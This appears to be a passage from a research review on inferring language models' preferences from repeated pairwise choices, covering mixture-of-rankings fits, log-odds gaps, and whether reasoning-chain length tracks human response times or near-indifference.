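| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
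| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

Describing the answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas took almost four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B, one for Gemma 4 31B, and 2.57 for the people in the original experiment. The main human ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, favors sparing children and pregnant women, and a second, with 26 percent, favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4's ranking resembles the first. A model that combined both human rankings equally might spare a child over a doctor half the time and the doctor the other half, yet be firm in every answer. A user who asked once would see only one of those answers.

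A mixture of rankings doesn't have to reflect conflicting values, though. City populations are facts, yet it took more than two rankings to describe how four of the seven models ordered them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st in its main ranking. This is closer to not knowing than to incomparability, since looking up the populations would show where Denver ranks.

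To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

### An example with three charities

The difference between coin flips and a mixture of rankings is easiest to see with three options. Suppose a model is offered a food bank, an animal shelter and a hospital, two at a time, and chooses the food bank over the shelter exactly half the time. The table shows five processes that could produce this result and what each implies for the other two pairs.

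| How the model chooses | Food bank over shelter | Food bank over hospital | Shelter over hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One noisy ranking: food bank and shelter tied, hospital lower | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Half the time food bank, shelter, hospital; half the time shelter, hospital, food bank | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half the time food bank, shelter, hospital; half the time the exact reverse | 50% | 50% | 50% |
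| Prefers the shelter to the hospital, can't compare either with the food bank, and then flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first pair can't distinguish between any of these explanations, but the other pairs can distinguish between some. If the food bank and the shelter have the same value, they must do equally well against the hospital. In the third row they don't, so neither a tie nor general coin-flipping can explain the pattern. Adding a third ranking (hospital, food bank, shelter) with equal weight would produce a cycle, in which the food bank beats the shelter, the shelter beats the hospital and the hospital beats the food bank, each two-thirds of the time.

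Two of the rows are a problem for this method. When two rankings are exact opposites and equally common, every pair comes out at 50 percent, as it does with coin flips. The last row, incomparability, gives the same frequencies as the mixture in the third row, so a program that fits mixtures would report two rankings for a model that has only one incomplete ranking. The last row is in effect a failed small-improvement test, with the shelter as the improved version of the hospital.

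Asking the model to rank all three charities in a single answer would help. Exact opposites would produce only two of the six possible rankings, as would the mixture in the third row, whereas a coin-flipper would produce all six. A model that can't place the food bank should sometimes also put it in the middle, if it picks freely among the rankings that keep the shelter above the hospital. The researcher would have to shuffle the order of the charities in the question.

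### When the fit fails

Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true rankings. It worked well with few rankings and moderate noise, but failed when most answers were random or when there were many similar rankings. The method is therefore least reliable for models that mostly choose at random, which researchers studying default answers most want to identify. With five rankings, it also consistently underestimated the random-answer share, α, so a low α from a fit with many rankings is weak evidence that the model compares the options.

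The fit allows at most five rankings, so values such as 4.89 may only reflect that limit. The researchers acknowledge that errors affecting several items in the same way can also look like extra rankings. On the Moral Machine, the mixture found one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, but the model broke the transitivity rule more than one noisy ranking should, in every wording and order, so something besides a mixture must have contributed.

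Some of these models write out their reasoning before they choose, and Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing that reasoning as an independent check. If it is mostly about vulnerability when the model chooses the child, and mostly about the doctor's value to society when the model chooses the doctor, a mixture becomes much more plausible.

### What the log-odds gap offers instead of time

The time a model takes to produce a single letter is uninformative. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can instead use the log-odds gap, which shows after one question how close the model came to giving the other answer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes earlier research on logic problems in which this gap was larger on the items that people answered faster.

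Response time can add information that a person's choices don't provide, such as whether they answered hastily. The log-odds gap, however, is only the choice frequency in another form, so a gap of 0.2 is equivalent to a frequency of 55 percent. Using the gap spares researchers from collecting thousands of samples, but it doesn't let them distinguish a slight preference from a strong one diluted by random answers.

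The gap is also less useful after a model has reasoned. By then the text usually contains the conclusion, so the final letter is nearly certain even if the choice was close.

### Reasoning length and human response times

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of steps before answering, and the number of tokens in that chain is another possible substitute for response time. Davidson reports that de Varda and colleagues compared this number with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning task, such as arithmetic and logic, and found correlations between 0.34 and 0.89.

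Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used 160 short puzzles that ask which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a story. After adjusting for puzzle length, because longer puzzles take longer to read, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between the length of seven reasoning models' chains and the time 120 people took. For DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out steps on request, the correlation was 0.20.

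A single chain is a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged many chains per puzzle, at the developers' recommended temperatures, the correlation for GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The correlation settled after 8 to 19 chains per puzzle, depending on the model.

All these tasks have right answers, but Davidson studied judgement calls. In that study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

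The experiment made some choices harder by giving both posts the same slur, or no slur, which removed the most obvious difference between them. People took 31 percent longer over these pairs than over the others, and the models wrote between 51 and 306 percent more reasoning tokens. For single decisions, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19, so the length of one chain is a weak predictor of how long a particular person would take over a particular pair. When Davidson averaged over all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of pairs had no such effect, so the same kinds of pair were hard for both people and models.

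### Is the choice close when the chain is long?

Davidson's experiment comes close to testing whether models reason longer when they are nearly indifferent. But two posts with the same slur could still differ in topic, the author's race and gender, and the number of likes, so a model may have had a clear preference once it considered these. Each model also judged each pair only once, so its choice frequencies are unknown.

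Some indirect evidence links longer reasoning to near ties. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned the least, it chose the same post as the human participant 75 to 95 percent of the time. Where it reasoned the most, agreement fell to between 51 and 63 percent. Near ties would produce agreement near one half, but so would firm differences in how people and models weigh the secondary details.

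Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have used some of the extra tokens to look for something to break the tie, provided that the summaries of its reasoning reflect how it reached its choice. Human raters read 200 of these summaries. The posts' topic came up in 95 percent of summaries when the slurs were the same, compared with 78 percent when they differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs were the same.

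*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also compares reasoning chains with human judgements. The models it tested rated how likely a conclusion was. Gemini 3's chains were longer for items on which people's ratings were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation between chain length and people's response times was no higher than 0.25 for any model. Reasoning length may therefore be a better guide to how contestable a question is than to how long people take to answer it. Neither is the same as indifference. People who disagree, for example, may each be certain.

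### Long chains on easy questions

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains about confusing sentences, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which seems fine until one tries to work out what it compares. The control sentence replaced "John" with "boys". On average, the confusing sentences produced chains more than 1,000 tokens longer than their controls did, as one would expect if harder sentences lead to longer chains.

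But the chains for the controls were also long. Most were about 1,000 tokens, with a second cluster around 3,000, even for questions as simple as who graduated from high school. The model often went over the same reasoning again, repeated whole phrases, or continued after reaching an answer. A 1,000-token chain from this model is therefore not evidence of a close comparison.

Other models also keep reasoning after they reach an answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a case in which a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then added 452 more. When studying preferences, researchers could count only the tokens before the model first chooses an option. They could also record whether it later switches options, which would be a better sign of a close choice than repetition.

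Short chains of reasoning can also mislead. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) examined failed attempts on mathematics problems of four difficulty levels. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The simplest explanation is that the models abandoned lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. If they do the same with preferences, a model that can't compare two options may write less than one that finds them nearly equal.

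*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that the total length of a model's reasoning reflects both how strongly the model reacts to difficulty and how long it continues after encountering it. A correlation across questions can't separate the two. Both factors also affect a person's response time, but she could use that time for something else, while a model may have no comparable reason to stop.

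Researchers might also lengthen a model's reasoning on purpose, as a version of the effort test for satisficing. If the model's even answers come from too little work, they should become rarer when it reasons more. Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that the model will reason more. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* asked DeepSeek-R1 to think about mathematics problems for a set number of tokens. The model used about 8,000 whatever the request, and raising the request from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened its answers by only 5 percent. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set formal limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens instead, but the number of tokens used still differed from the limit, in ways that depended on the provider. An effort test therefore has to compare answers by the tokens used, not by the limits.

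### Correcting for length

Some researchers look for signs of effort in a model's internal activity, where length itself can distort the result. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treat each list as a point in space, so that a chain of reasoning traces a path. They measure how direct the path is:

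directness = distance from start to end / total length of the path

Longer paths score lower on directness simply because they have more steps. If every step went in a random direction, the distance from start to end would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so directness would be about 10 percent after 100 steps and 5 percent after 400.

Gjølbye and colleagues found that, across 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, harder problems produced longer chains of reasoning and less direct paths. They then estimated how direct a path would be from the chain's length alone and subtracted that estimate. After this correction, harder problems went with more direct paths. The result was clearest in programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for six reasoning models and −0.04 for similar models without reasoning training.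 In logic, the two groups hardly differed (0.26 and 0.24).

A researcher who compared internal activity on close and easy *preferences* without this correction could make the same mistake. If close choices produced longer chains of reasoning, their paths would look less direct, and she might interpret that as hesitation. But the correction doesn't make length a better measure of closeness. For that, researchers need to compare one model's responses to questions of similar wording and size.

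For example, a model might write an average of 900 tokens when both options are the same $1,000 grant to a food bank, and 950 when one of the food bank grants is $1,100. When it compares the food bank with an animal shelter, it writes 2,000 tokens and chooses each half the time. When the shelter's grant doubles, it writes 1,300 and chooses the shelter 95 percent of the time. The model reasons longest on the question where it splits evenly between the food bank and the shelter, so it probably compared them before choosing. If it wrote 2,000 tokens on all four questions, the length would only reflect its usual style.

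Differences like these take many samples to establish. Suppose about two-thirds of a model's chains on a question are between half and twice the typical length. Detecting a 50 percent difference in length between two questions with the usual 80 percent power would then require about 47 chains per question, and detecting a 20 percent difference would require about 230 per question.

Even if a model's reasoning were clearly longest when it picks each of two charities about equally often, that wouldn't show whether it is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Slow answers in people are ambiguous in the same way. If the model finds the charities nearly equal, a small improvement to one should shift its choices and shorten its reasoning. If it can't make the trade-off, the same improvement should change its choices and reasoning length very little.
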